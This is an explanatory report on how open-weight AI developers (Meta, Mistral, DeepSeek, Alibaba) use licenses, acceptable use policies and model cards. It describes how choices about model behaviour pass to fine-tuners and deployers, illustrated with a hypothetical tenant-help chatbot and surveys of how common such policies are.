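# Open-Weight Developers' Acceptable Use Policies and the Delegation of Behavior Choices to Deployers

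## What does an open-weight developer release besides the weights?

An open-weight model is an artificial-intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Meta in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek and Alibaba (maker of the Qwen models) in China have all released open-weight language models. Along with the weights, developers nearly always publish a description of the model, usually a license, and sometimes a list of forbidden uses. These documents deal mostly with what people may do with the model, and much less with how the model should treat the people it answers or classifies. The organizations that later adapt the model decide much of that themselves.

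The parameters are the *weights*. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that a neural network passes information through layers of small processing units, and that a weight is the strength of one connection between two units. Training adjusts the weights until the model makes fewer mistakes. A company that keeps the finished weights on its own servers can watch for misuse, send a correction to every customer at once, or switch the model off. It loses these controls if it publishes the weights. Hosting sites can take down their copies, but nobody can recall the copies people have already saved, and those people don't have to install a corrected version.

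Most open-weight models are not open source, though people often call them that, because the developer keeps back the training data and the training code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition and finds none that includes the data recipe the definition requires. Someone who downloads a model can therefore change its behavior but will struggle to trace where that behavior came from. Open-weight models are still heavily used. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most-used models by volume of text in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, had open weights, and that seven of those eight came from Chinese developers. The count excludes people who use a chatbot such as ChatGPT directly and copies running on private machines, so it is only a rough guide to the whole market.

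### One model's route to a tenant

In a hypothetical example, a developer called Northmere trains a model called Tarn and uploads the weights to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. A small software firm, the *fine-tuner*, downloads them and trains Tarn further on several thousand letters between landlords and tenants. A cloud company, the *host*, runs the altered model on its own machines and sells access to it. A housing association, the *deployer*, buys access and uses the model on its help page for tenants and to rank repair requests by urgency.

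A tenant types that her boiler has failed and asks whether she may withhold rent until someone fixes it. Her neighbor, who has never seen the help page, reported a leak by telephone. A clerk typed in his report, and Tarn ranked it low. Both are *affected persons*, and neither agreed to anything Northmere wrote.

Authors use different terms for these roles. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, lists model adapters, hosting services and application developers in its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), and for open models it divides the work of reducing risk among them. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, use "deployer" for the firm that adapts a model and "user" for the business that uses it, so the housing association would be a user. Their chain ends with a "recipient", someone who feels the effect of the system but had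 no part in producing it, such as the neighbor with the leak.

Real supply chains are more complicated than Tarn's. One organization can hold several roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which researches models, supplies them to others and runs its own chatbot. A chain can also be longer. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes a healthcare app whose maker fine-tunes another organization's language model, and counts at least four contributors to the finished product.

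Companies don't pass knowledge down the chain very well. Reed and colleagues argue that developers know their models' limits and typical failures but can't see how people will use them, while the businesses deploying the models know the use but may never hear of the failures. Some of this is due to commercial secrecy. But some risks arise only when different companies' choices combine, so no single company has a warning to pass on. Suppose Tarn has learned from the landlords' letters to keep its answers short, and the housing association has told it to stay off legal topics. Each choice is defensible, but together they could mean that a tenant without heating gets a two-line answer that omits the emergency repair service.

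### Where the behavior comes from

Northmere influences Tarn's behavior mainly after *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given the tenant's question, a base model might add three more questions, as if continuing a web forum page. During the next stage, *post-training*, Northmere shows the model examples of good answers and then rewards the outputs its reviewers prefer. Tarn learns its tone and its refusals at this stage. Suppose Northmere also trains it to answer legal questions by stating the general rule and suggesting that the user see an adviser. That is Tarn's *default behavior*, what it does before anyone downstream changes anything.

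The release also includes a *chat template*, a short piece of code that formats a conversation as the single string of text the model reads. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, explains that a chat model still only continues text, so it needs special markers to indicate where the user's message stops and the reply begins. Two chat models built on the same Mistral base model expect different markers, and either would perform far worse with the wrong ones.

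A template can also change a model's behavior while the weights stay the same. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) asked eight small chat models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families questions about themselves, with and without their templates. With the template, 53% of answers contained a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI", compared with 36% without it. Removing the template also raised the share of answers that talked about feeling and wondering from 1% to 15%. The base versions of the same models gave disclaimers in 12% of answers, so training after pretraining accounts for more of the difference (24 points) than the template does (17), but 17 points is a large effect for a formatting file. The experiment used ten prompts to test one narrow habit in models of at most nine billion parameters. Maczan did not test whether templates have a similar effect on more serious behavior,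 such as refusing a dangerous request.

*Fine-tuning* changes the weights themselves, using much the same methods as the developer's post-training. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) note that if a developer trains a model to refuse to give advice on acquiring chemical weapons, a later developer may be able to override that training. They add that a modification can also raise risk unintentionally. Fine-tuning could change Tarn's behavior in a subtler way that nobody intended. If landlords' staff wrote most of the letters in the fine-tuning data, Tarn may learn to answer any question about rent with a reminder that rent is due, even though nobody at the software firm chose that policy.

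The housing association does not need a training run. It writes a *system prompt*, instructions that its software places before every conversation and that the tenant normally never sees. Hugging Face's guide gives the example of a model instructed to reply in the style of a pirate. When asked how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, the model correctly answers none, in pirate dialect. The association uses its prompt to instruct the model not to discuss compensation or withholding rent.

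The last items are *filters*, separate programs that check what goes into the model and what comes out. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and other parts. A developer that runs its own system can put a filter on every request. Someone who downloads only the weights gets no filter, and the host or the deployer decides whether to add one. The association adds one that replaces any answer mentioning a lawyer with its office telephone number.

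So the tenant asks about her rent and receives a telephone number, whereas Northmere's default would have given her the general rule and pointed her to an adviser. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) observes that companies that face the public, like the association, heavily influence how people encounter and understand a model. Here, the association's two small additions hid the behavior Northmere had trained.

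### License, policy, card and specification

Four kinds of document can accompany an open-weight model. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, distinguish three by function: model cards inform, acceptable use policies set norms, and licenses create legal obligations. They warn against grouping these as "transparency", since each works by a different mechanism. Their scheme doesn't include the fourth, the model specification. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. The lines in the table's last column are invented for Tarn.

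| Document | Whom it addresses | People or the model? | A line Northmere might write |
|---|---|---|---|
| License | Anyone who copies, changes or passes on the weights | People | You may change and share Tarn if you keep this notice. |
| Acceptable use policy | Anyone who uses the model or builds on it | People | Do not use Tarn for the unlicensed practice of law. |
| Model card | Anyone deciding whether and how to use the model | Neither: it describes the model | Tarn makes more errors on housing law than on tax law. |
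| Model specification | The developer's training staff, and the public | The model | Asked about legal rights, Tarn should explain the general rule and suggest an adviser. |

Three of these lines concern law, but they have different functions. The policy line forbids people from using Tarn in a certain way. A fine-tuner or deployer can obey it and still have Tarn explain the tenant's rights, refuse to discuss them, or change the subject. Only the specification line determines how Tarn should answer her, and a specification affects the model only through training. Northmere's staff can train Tarn to follow it, but once the weights are public, a fine-tuner is allowed to train Tarn not to, unless the license or use policy forbids that.

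Chae and colleagues report that some developers build the use policy into the license, while others publish it as a separate page beside a standard open-source license. In January 2026, 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face had a model card. The safety passages in model cards often contain only a general warning that the model may produce harmful content, without describing how the model was tested.

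### What counts as a stated reason

None of these documents has to contain reasons. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) provides a useful, long-used standard from administrative law for judging whether one does.

In 1977 the federal government ordered carmakers to fit new cars with either airbags or automatic seatbelts, and expected about 60% to have airbags. By 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99%, mostly of a kind that drivers could permanently detach. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration repealed the rule, concluding that it might no longer improve safety much and would cost about $1 billion. Insurers sued. The Court found the repeal arbitrary because the agency had not adequately explained it, and sent the matter back to the agency. Four tests of a stated reason can be drawn from the decision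 and later law.

The explanation must state the rule's *purpose*. Congress passed the underlying statute to reduce deaths and injuries on the road, and an agency may not base a rule on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. No legislature sets the aims of a company's use policy, so a developer faces a milder test and only has to say what the rule is for.

An agency must link the facts to its rule by showing what the Court called a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". The justices disagreed about whether the agency's link was good enough. Drivers in the available studies had used automatic belts more than twice as often as manual ones, but the agency doubted that those drivers were typical. Five justices let that doubt stand but faulted the agency for overlooking inertia, which favors the use of automatic belts because they keep working until someone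 detaches them. The other four thought the agency had explained this part of its decision adequately.

It must address alternatives. If detachable belts were the problem, the government could have required airbags. "Not one sentence of its rulemaking statement discusses the airbags-only option", the Court wrote, and all nine justices agreed on this point. They did not require the agency to survey every conceivable option, but it had to discuss airbags because the existing rule already provided for them and the agency itself had judged them effective.

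An agency must also *reply to serious objections*. Under *State Farm*, it may not ignore "an important aspect of the problem", and the Court applied that standard more strictly in *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). The agency had designed a single ozone plan for 23 states. Commenters warned that its cost calculations might not hold if some states dropped out. Court rulings then prevented the plan from applying to 12 of the states, and the agency relied on a clause that kept it in force for the rest. The Court suspended the plan by five votes to four because the clause sidestepped the objection. A contributor to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, saw the failure to answer comments as the real issue in dispute.

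In *State Farm*, the Court refused to consider several arguments that industry lawyers made against airbags because the agency had never made them itself. By the same logic, an explanation that a company's spokesperson improvises after a complaint does not supply the reason missing from its published policy.

As written in the table, Northmere's ban on the unlicensed practice of law passes none of the four tests. Suppose Northmere added that the ban exists to keep people from losing their homes over bad advice, that Tarn misstated notice periods in one in eight answers during testing, and that testers ignored the warning label Northmere tried first. Suppose it also acknowledged that tenants who cannot afford a lawyer will lose some help, and explained that the ban still allows general legal information for that reason. A reader could still think the rule mistaken, but would now have Northmere's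 reasons to argue with. That is much of the standard's appeal. The Court insisted that judges must not replace an agency's judgment with their own, so the tests measure whether someone has given reasons, not whether the rule is wise.

The duty binds public agencies, not AI companies, and serves here only as a yardstick. Richard Pierce, a law professor at George Washington University, writes in The Regulatory Review's *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (2026) that it may not apply even to the President, and that a Court committed to the bare text of the statute could narrow it. One can also fairly object to applying it to companies at all, because an agency wields public power and has to collect comments before it acts, while a developer is giving away a file. But the tenant did not choose Tarn, just as a driver does not choose the federal safety standard, and somebody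 decided what she would be told. Who owes her the reasons for that decision: Northmere, the fine-tuner, the host or the housing association? And can she get those reasons from a license, a use policy, a model card or a specification?

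## What do the terms of Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen require of users?

These four companies' terms contain almost nothing about what a model should tell a tenant. Meta attaches 22 rules to Llama 4, its most recent Llama family, all of which apply to people or businesses. Mistral has a similar list but exempts the models that anyone can download. DeepSeek attached restrictions to its weights until the end of 2024 and then moved to the MIT license, which contains none. Alibaba releases most of its open Qwen models under Apache 2.0, which doesn't restrict uses either.

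### Sorting the Llama 4 rules

Meta released Llama 4 on April 5, 2025 with a license and a separate acceptable use policy, which ScanCode LicenseDB's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy 2025* reproduces in full. The policy has five numbered headings. Three contain 20 lettered rules in total, and the other two are each a single rule, which makes 22 rules. The first lettered rule lists six examples of crime, and counting them separately would raise the total to 27 but hardly change the proportions.

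Twenty-one of the rules concern the *user's conduct*. People may not use Llama 4 for terrorism, harassment, malware, spam, fake reviews or the unlicensed practice of a profession, among other things. Much of this is already illegal. The rules on physical danger go further and cover military work, guns of any kind, and the operation of critical infrastructure, transport technology and heavy machinery. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of an electricity supplier that wants help managing Burlington's grid. The supplier may not use Llama for that, but it may use Llama for work unrelated to running the grid.

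In its FAQ, Meta also broadens the policy's rule on disinformation. The policy lists disinformation under intentional deception, but Meta defines it to include inaccurate information that misleads people, even unintentionally. An honest mistake about notice periods on a tenants' help page could fit that definition. Researchers, government agencies and others whose planned uses are banned can write to Meta, which considers exceptions case by case.

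Only one rule is a *duty of the deployer*, the requirement to "appropriately disclose to end users any known dangers" of the system. The conduct rules also contain two smaller duties, to report child sexual abuse material and to check users' ages where the law requires it. Counting those separately would bring the deployer's duties to three.

None of the rules specifies how the model should behave, though two of Meta's come close. Meta forbids people to represent Llama's output as human-generated, so a deployer that passed its chatbot off as a human clerk would break the policy. But Meta doesn't require the model itself to say it is an AI when asked. Meta also forbids people to "circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", or to switch on functions Meta has disabled. A fine-tuner who deliberately trained Llama 4 to stop refusing questions about weapons would probably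 break that rule. The rule protects some of the model's default behavior, but the policy doesn't list which behaviors.

If the software firm in the tenant's story had started from Llama 4 instead of Tarn, the housing association could still tell the model to avoid discussing withholding rent, and could still replace an answer with a telephone number, without breaking any of the 22 rules. If the association knew that the model misstated notice periods, it would arguably have to warn tenants on the help page. It wouldn't have to warn the neighbor who telephoned about his leak, because he isn't an end user. The policy forbids discrimination and "other unlawful or harmful conduct" in housing, which might cover ranking his repair badly, but it doesn't entitle him to an explanation.

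The other developers' lists have a similar makeup. The table's counts are based on the headings in Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) and the items in Attachment A of DeepSeek's 2023 license. Alibaba's own Qwen license of September 2024 has no list of forbidden uses, only a general duty to obey the law. The counts exclude commercial conditions and duties to credit the developer.

| Document | Rules on conduct | Duties of the deployer | Rules on the model's behavior | Does it cover downloaded weights? |
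|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 4 policy | 21 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Mistral, usage policy | 10 | 0 | 0 | No |
| DeepSeek, Attachment A | 11 | 0 | 0 | Yes, for releases up to V3 in December 2024 |
| Alibaba, Qwen license | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes, for Qwen2.5-72B |

### How Meta ties the rules to the weights

Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) requires users to follow the company's acceptable use policy and gives its web address. Naming the policy in this way makes it part of the license, a technique called *incorporation by reference*, so a breach of the policy is also a breach of the license. People accept these terms by clicking "I Accept" or by using or distributing any part of the model.

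The flow-down clause is fairly light. Anyone who passes on Llama 4, or a product that contains it, must provide a copy of the license but doesn't have to write the restrictions into their own contract with the next recipient. The license incorporates the policy by web address, and the policy forbids users to let others use Llama 4 for anything on its list of prohibited uses. In the tenant's story, the software firm would give the license to the host, and the host would give it to the association.

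It's less clear how far down the chain the policy applies. Under its opening lines, anyone who accesses or uses Llama 4 agrees to it. Read literally, that includes a tenant who has never heard of Meta but asks a chatbot built on Llama 4 about her boiler. Whether a court would hold her to the policy is a separate question.

Meta has stricter rules about credit. A product that contains Llama 4 must prominently display "Built with Llama" on a related website, screen or document. Every copy of the model must include a text file with a fixed copyright notice. Anyone who uses Llama 4 or its output to train or improve another model, and then distributes that model, must give it a name that begins with "Llama". The software firm would have to call its housing model something like Llama Rentwise instead of Rentwise.

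The naming rule covers models that contain none of Meta's weights. In an example from Meta's FAQ, a developer who generates text with Llama 3.1 and trains a separate model on it must give the new model a name like "Llama Xxxx". Meta considers "Built with Llama" prominent enough in the first few sentences of an announcement, but not on the last page of a four-page article. The FAQ gives three examples of how to display credit but none of a "known danger" that a deployer would have to disclose.

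#### Who may not have the license

Two further terms depend on who the user is. The first requires a company to get separate permission from Meta if its products, together with those of its affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before Llama 4's release. The count includes people who have never used Llama. Under the license's wording, a company that passed 700 million a year later would not need permission. Meta can refuse permission at its sole discretion. The condition doesn't apply to people who receive Llama inside a finished product.

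In the second term, below the policy's list of forbidden uses, Meta withholds the license for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. Both released Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, accept images, so the exclusion covers both. Meta included the same exclusion in its policies for Llama 3.2 and 3.3.

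End users are exempt from the EU exclusion. Going by Meta's FAQ, an American firm could build a help page that runs on Llama 4 and sell it to a housing association in Rotterdam for its tenants to use, but a Dutch firm could not fine-tune the model for them. An employee who lives in the EU and works for an American company may use the model at work but not for private projects. The American company may have developers in its own EU office work on the model, but a separate EU affiliate may not take part. The exclusion therefore gives people in the EU little protection from the model, if protection was the aim, because it depends on where the licensee is and not on who will encounter the product.

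#### Changes, termination and liability

The Llama 4 license has no clause that lets Meta change it. However, it incorporates the acceptable use policy by pointing to a web page, and the policy refers readers to that same page for the "most recent copy". Neither text specifies whether someone who downloaded the model in April 2025 must follow a policy version that Meta posts two years later.

Meta has mostly changed its rules by issuing a new policy with a new model. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* has 20 rules by the same count. It lacks the ban on removing safety measures, a rule against connecting Llama to tools designed for unlawful purposes, and the EU exclusion. Some changes to the license have given users more freedom. The blogger kemitchell's *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* shows that between April and July 2024 Meta dropped a ban on using Llama to improve other companies'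 language models. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) is nearly identical to the later license for Llama 4, apart from names, dates and web addresses.

Meta sometimes edits a license it has already posted. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reports in its *Change record* (2026) that Meta replaced three web addresses in the online Llama 3 license on August 13, 2026, including the one for the use policy. The edit changed no duties, but a copy of the license saved in 2024 still has the policy's old address.

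Meta may terminate the license if a user breaches any of its terms, and the user must then delete the model. The license also ends automatically if a user sues Meta or anyone else claiming that Llama 4 or its output infringes the user's intellectual property. Meta acknowledges in the FAQ that it cannot see what people type into a downloaded model or what the model produces. It publishes an email address for reporting violations, but it may never learn of a breach that nobody reports.

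Under the license, a fine-tuner owns the changes it makes to Llama 4 but also takes on most of the risk. Meta supplies the model "as is", without warranties, and makes users solely responsible for judging whether it suits their purpose. It excludes liability for lost profits and for indirect or consequential losses. Users must also indemnify Meta, which means covering the cost of claims that outsiders bring against it over the users' use or distribution of the model. If the tenant lost her home because of a wrong answer and sued Meta, the housing association might have to cover Meta's costs.

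#### Muse Glimmer

Meta's newer, smaller open model, released in August 2026, has different terms. Its model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, gives the license as Apache 2.0. The card lists illegal uses and any use that Apache 2.0 prohibits as out of scope, but Apache 2.0 prohibits almost no uses, since its conditions concern notices, trademarks and patents. The card also mentions a usage policy, but Apache 2.0 has no clause that would incorporate one.

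The card is more specific than the single deployer duty in the Llama 4 policy. Meta makes deployers responsible for assessing and reducing risks to people under 18 where they may use a system built on Muse Glimmer. It also recommends that developers run their own safety tests and have a person confirm any irreversible action. But the license doesn't make any of this a condition for using the weights.

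### Mistral's policy covers its own servers

Mistral's usage policy took effect on November 28, 2025 and applies to its chat assistant and the other products on its platform. The policy explicitly excludes products running on a customer's or partner's infrastructure, as well as "our open-source AI models and products". Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025), effective the same day, require customers to follow the usage policy when they use Mistral's infrastructure.

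How a user gets the model therefore determines whether the ten headings of prohibitions in Mistral's policy apply. If the housing association buys access from Mistral, it must follow the policy. If it downloads the weights or rents the same model from one of Mistral's partners, the policy doesn't apply, though the partner may have its own rules.

Mistral forbids giving professional advice "without proper qualification", and its examples include interpreting the law and recommending legal action. Meta's equivalent rule covers only the unauthorized or unlicensed practice of a profession. A housing association using Mistral's servers might reasonably worry that explaining when a tenant can withhold rent would break the policy, and might instruct the model to give the tenant a telephone number instead. Mistral's policy doesn't require that response, but it would give the association a reason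 to choose it.

Mistral can update the policy and invites users to check it often. The edits in 2026 were mostly small. For June, ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) lists a new product name, a web form for reporting violations, and a weaker commitment on response times. Mistral had promised to "investigate promptly" and now promises to take the necessary measures "as soon as possible". In September, ConductAtlas found only new navigation links and language options. The policy still excluded open models in July, when ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026) quoted the exclusion. The November 2025 text did not mention malware, but a September 2026 copy held by ConductAtlas includes a rule against creating malware and exploiting vulnerabilities. Mistral can suspend or close the account of a customer who breaks these rules, but it can't use this remedy against someone without an account.

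People who download Mistral's models get the terms of the individual license:

- Mistral Large 3 and Mistral Small 4 have Apache 2.0 licenses, as Mistral AI and Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) state.
- Mistral Medium 3.5, which Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5* (2026) dates to April 28, 2026, has a modified MIT license with exceptions for companies with large revenue. In the modified text that Mistral AI publishes on Hugging Face, a company has no rights at all if its worldwide revenue exceeded $20 million in the preceding month. The condition extends to modified versions of the model.
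- Mistral Large 4 followed as downloadable weights on October 29, 2026. Its license is an adapted MIT license that leaves the model free until a company sells model hosting, as Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, explains.

In the tenant's story, the revenue condition might stop a large landlord from using Medium 3.5, and the hosting condition would affect the cloud company that sells access to Large 4. Both conditions depend on the company's size or line of business, and neither would change what the tenant reads.

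Mistral has been unusually direct about leaving decisions about model behavior to users. In its documentation page *Model weights*, Mistral AI says its earlier open models are "not tuned for safety" because it wants users to test and refine moderation for their own purposes. It refers anyone who wants a safer model to a tutorial on adding guardrails.

### DeepSeek's terms depend on the release

DeepSeek's restrictive license, version 1.0, is dated October 23, 2023. It covered the weights of the company's first language and coding models later that year, then those of V2 (May 2024) and V3 (December 2024). DeepSeek released the accompanying code under the MIT license, so anyone who checked only the code's terms could easily mistake them for the model's.

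Attachment A lists eleven forbidden uses. Many resemble Meta's and Mistral's rules, such as the bans on breaking the law, harming minors, and spreading falsehoods to hurt someone. DeepSeek also bans all military use. Its ban on fully automated decisions that adversely affect a person's legal rights has no direct counterpart in the Llama 4 policy. Suppose the association had built its repair queue on V3 and sent out plumbers strictly in the model's order, with no clerk able to step in. If the delay then deprived the neighbor of a repair he was legally entitled to, the association might have broken the license. It could comply by putting a person in charge of the queue, but it still wouldn't have to tell the neighbor why his leak ranked low.

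DeepSeek's flow-down clause is much stricter than Meta's. Anyone who distributes the model, or hosts it for others to use remotely, must make the restrictions an enforceable part of their agreement with the next user and notify that user of them. The restrictions also cover derivatives, which DeepSeek defines to include a model trained to imitate the original's output. DeepSeek also reserved the right to restrict misuse remotely, though it's hard to see how it could do that to a copy on somebody else's computer.

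DeepSeek abandoned this approach on January 20, 2025, when it released its reasoning model R1 under the MIT license. It used the same license for an updated V3 in March and for later releases. The MIT license requires users to keep the copyright and permission notice, and it disclaims warranties and liability. It has no acceptable use policy, no requirement to pass restrictions on to later users, and no naming rule. The change applied to the new releases, so anyone still running the original V3 weights from December 2024 received them with the eleven restrictions.

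The R1 release also shows that a model's name is a poor guide to its terms. Alongside R1, DeepSeek published six smaller models, which it made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's output. The two built on Llama are still subject to Meta's license and acceptable use policy. Meta requires the names of models built on Llama to begin with "Llama", but one of the two is named DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B.

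People who use DeepSeek's own chatbot or API accept separate terms of use, which don't come with the MIT-licensed weights.

### Qwen's license and usage policy

Alibaba once used terms closer to Meta's for some of its models. Under the Qwen license of September 2024, which covered the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a company needed permission for commercial use if its product had more than 100 million monthly active users. Alibaba didn't tie this threshold to the release date as Meta did, so a company that grew past it later would also need permission. Anyone who used the model or its output to build and distribute another model had to display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in the documentation. Most of the other Qwen2.5 sizes already had Apache 2.0 licenses, and in April 2025 Alibaba released all the open Qwen3 models under the same license.

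Alibaba also publishes a Qwen Usage Policy. Such a policy can govern the company's own chat and cloud services, whose users must accept terms. It would apply to downloaded weights only if the license included an extra term like the one Meta wrote for Llama, and standard Apache 2.0 has no such term. A software firm that fine-tunes Qwen3 on landlords' letters and supplies it to a housing association must include a copy of the license, keep the existing notices and mark the files it changed. The firm can offer its own modifications on different terms, with or without rules about how the association treats its tenants.

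## How common are use restrictions, and are developers dropping them?

In January 2026, about one in five of the most-downloaded open-weight models came with an acceptable use policy. During the year, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and NVIDIA all adopted or kept licenses that forbid almost no uses. A few of the largest new models have commercial conditions, but only one of these companies' 2026 releases, Meta's Muse Spark Open, comes close to replacing rules about harm with such conditions.

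### Thirty policies in 2024

Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the April 2024 policies of 30 developers of foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks). Twelve of the developers had released the weights of their main model, while the other 18, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had not.

Klyman first checked the terms of service on each developer's website and used any content rules there that plausibly covered the developer's models. If there were none, Klyman checked the license of the developer's main model, and then any separate document that the terms or the license made binding.

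Klyman next read every policy line by line and listed each distinct use that it prohibited, 127 in all. A ban on "generating, promoting, or further distributing spam" counted once, as spam. Klyman then checked each policy against the full list and marked a use as prohibited only if the policy named it in nearly identical words.

No policy came close to listing every banned use. Anthropic's listed 69, Cohere's and OpenAI's 46 each, and those of two smaller companies, Reka and Writer, only 15 and 14. The most common bans, on disinformation and on harassment, each appeared in 26 policies. Bans on privacy violations, discrimination and harm to children each appeared in 21. Restrictions on other subjects were much less common. Nine policies restricted political content, eight medical advice, seven weapons, seven surveillance and four plagiarism.

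Some of this disagreement is only about wording. Nine developers didn't name harm to children, but they didn't necessarily allow it, since a general ban on illegal content would cover child sexual abuse material. Klyman's method gives a long, specific policy a higher count than a short, broad one, even if the two forbid much the same things.

The gap on medical advice is harder to attribute to drafting, because much medical advice is legal. Eight of the 30 policies had a rule on medical advice, and the other 22 didn't mention the subject. If a tenant asked a housing association's chatbot whether the mold in her bedroom could be causing her cough, a firm that had built the chatbot on a model covered by one of the eight would have had to consider how the rule applied.

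Governments had left most of these choices to developers. Klyman notes that Chinese guidance from February 2024 listed 31 risks that developers had to prohibit, including subverting state power and spreading false information. The European Union's AI Act and companies' voluntary commitments to the US government called for some disclosure about acceptable uses, but neither required developers to ban any particular use. Some developers also used their policies to stop competitors or whole industries from using their models, which has little to do with harm.

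A company that builds on several models may therefore have to follow several different lists of use restrictions. Shared licenses reduce this problem somewhat for open-weight models. For example, more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face used Meta's Llama 2 license. BigScience and BigCode, two international research collaborations, released models under Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs), which contain use restrictions that other developers can adopt.

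Klyman's count is a better guide to what companies wanted to forbid than to the restrictions that came with their weights. Of the policies Klyman counted for the 12 open-weight developers, only five were in model licenses. Three were standalone policies, and four were in terms of service. Klyman analyzed the website terms of DeepSeek, one of those four, but someone who only downloaded the weights would have received the company's 2023 model license, which had its own list of eleven forbidden uses.

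The study also can't show what share of developers had a policy, because all 30 developers in its comparison had one.

### The 500 most-downloaded models

Chae and colleagues checked whether each of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face, as of January 11, 2026, had an explicit license and an acceptable use policy. They also searched the model cards for safety-related words, using categories from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology.

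They found an explicit license for 425 of the 500 models (85.0%) and an acceptable use policy for 106 (21.2%). The table groups the models by their terms. The fourth row is the number of models left over, assuming the other groups don't overlap.

| Terms | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive license | 307 | 61.4% |
| Custom license with a use policy built in | 89 | 17.8% |
| Google's Gemma models, with a separate use policy | 17 | 3.4% |
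| Other explicit license | 12 | 2.4% |
| No explicit license | 75 | 15.0% |

Apache 2.0 covers 223 of the permissively licensed models, and MIT covers 63. The custom licenses include Meta's Llama licenses, the RAILs and DeepSeek's older agreement. Chae and colleagues excluded "partially restrictive" licenses, such as modified versions of MIT, from the permissive group. These probably make up much of the fourth row. If so, licenses with commercial conditions but no use policy were still rare at the start of 2026.

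Developers described risks much more often than they forbade uses. Chae and colleagues found safety-specific fields for 376 models, more than three times the number with a use policy. The amount of safety language in a model card depended mainly on the developer. Meta's and Google's cards contained many of the words the researchers searched for, while Qwen's contained few. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation, so a popular model was no more likely to have thorough documentation than a less popular one in the same group.

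Because companies tend to treat their models alike, one company's decision can change the totals considerably. Qwen models made up 96 of the 500.

### Why the survey leaves out Qwen's policy

Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues didn't count it because neither the model cards nor the license terms refer to it. They did count Google's separate policy for Gemma, which Gemma's model cards mention. In effect, they counted a policy only if someone reading the documents that come with the model would learn that it exists.

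Counting the 96 Qwen models as having a policy would raise the number with one from 106 to 202, or from 21.2% to 40.4% of the sample. The share with permissive licenses would stay at 61.4%, but nearly a third of those models would also have a policy. Leaving Qwen out of the sample would put the share with a policy at about 26%.

The 40% figure is closer to the share of popular models whose developer has published a list of unacceptable uses somewhere. The 21% figure better reflects how often a software firm would find use restrictions by reading a model's card and license. A firm could fine-tune Qwen and sell the result to a housing association without ever seeing Alibaba's policy. Whether the policy could still bind the firm is a separate legal question.

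Chae and colleagues see the custom licenses as evidence of "growing recognition" that standard open-source licenses may not be enough for AI models, but a survey from a single day can't show growth. A ranking by downloads also gives weight to older models that people still use, so it may be slow to reflect policy changes. They say, for instance, that DeepSeek applies its own restrictive agreement to the models it didn't make by distillation (training one model on another's output). That is true of the original V3 from December 2024, but R1 and later releases have the MIT license. Comparing successive releases from the same developer better shows whether restrictions are disappearing.

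### The licenses of 2026

Meta changed its license terms the most. Llama 4 came with 22 rules on use, a limit for companies with more than 700 million monthly users, and a naming rule. On August 10, 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that can run on a personal computer, under Apache 2.0. The license covers the full weights, the compressed versions, the image encoder and a small extra model that speeds up text generation. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends the model for coding, document analysis and personal assistants. The programmer Willison (2026) welcomed the "clean Apache 2.0 license" in his blog post *Introducing Muse Glimmer* as an improvement on the "janky Llama licenses of old".

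The Hugging Face page *Optime 30B*, by arpecious, illustrates the new freedom in naming models. It offers a model called Optime with Meta's Muse Glimmer card attached. If Optime had been built on Llama 4, Meta's license would have required a name beginning with "Llama", but Apache 2.0 has no such rule.

The status of Meta's usage policy is less clear. Muse Glimmer's model card mentions one, but Apache 2.0 doesn't incorporate it. Baseten, a company that hosts models, nevertheless tells its customers that Apache 2.0 allows commercial use of Muse Glimmer "subject to its terms and usage policy". This could easily mislead customers into thinking the policy is part of the license, especially since Llama 4's policy was.

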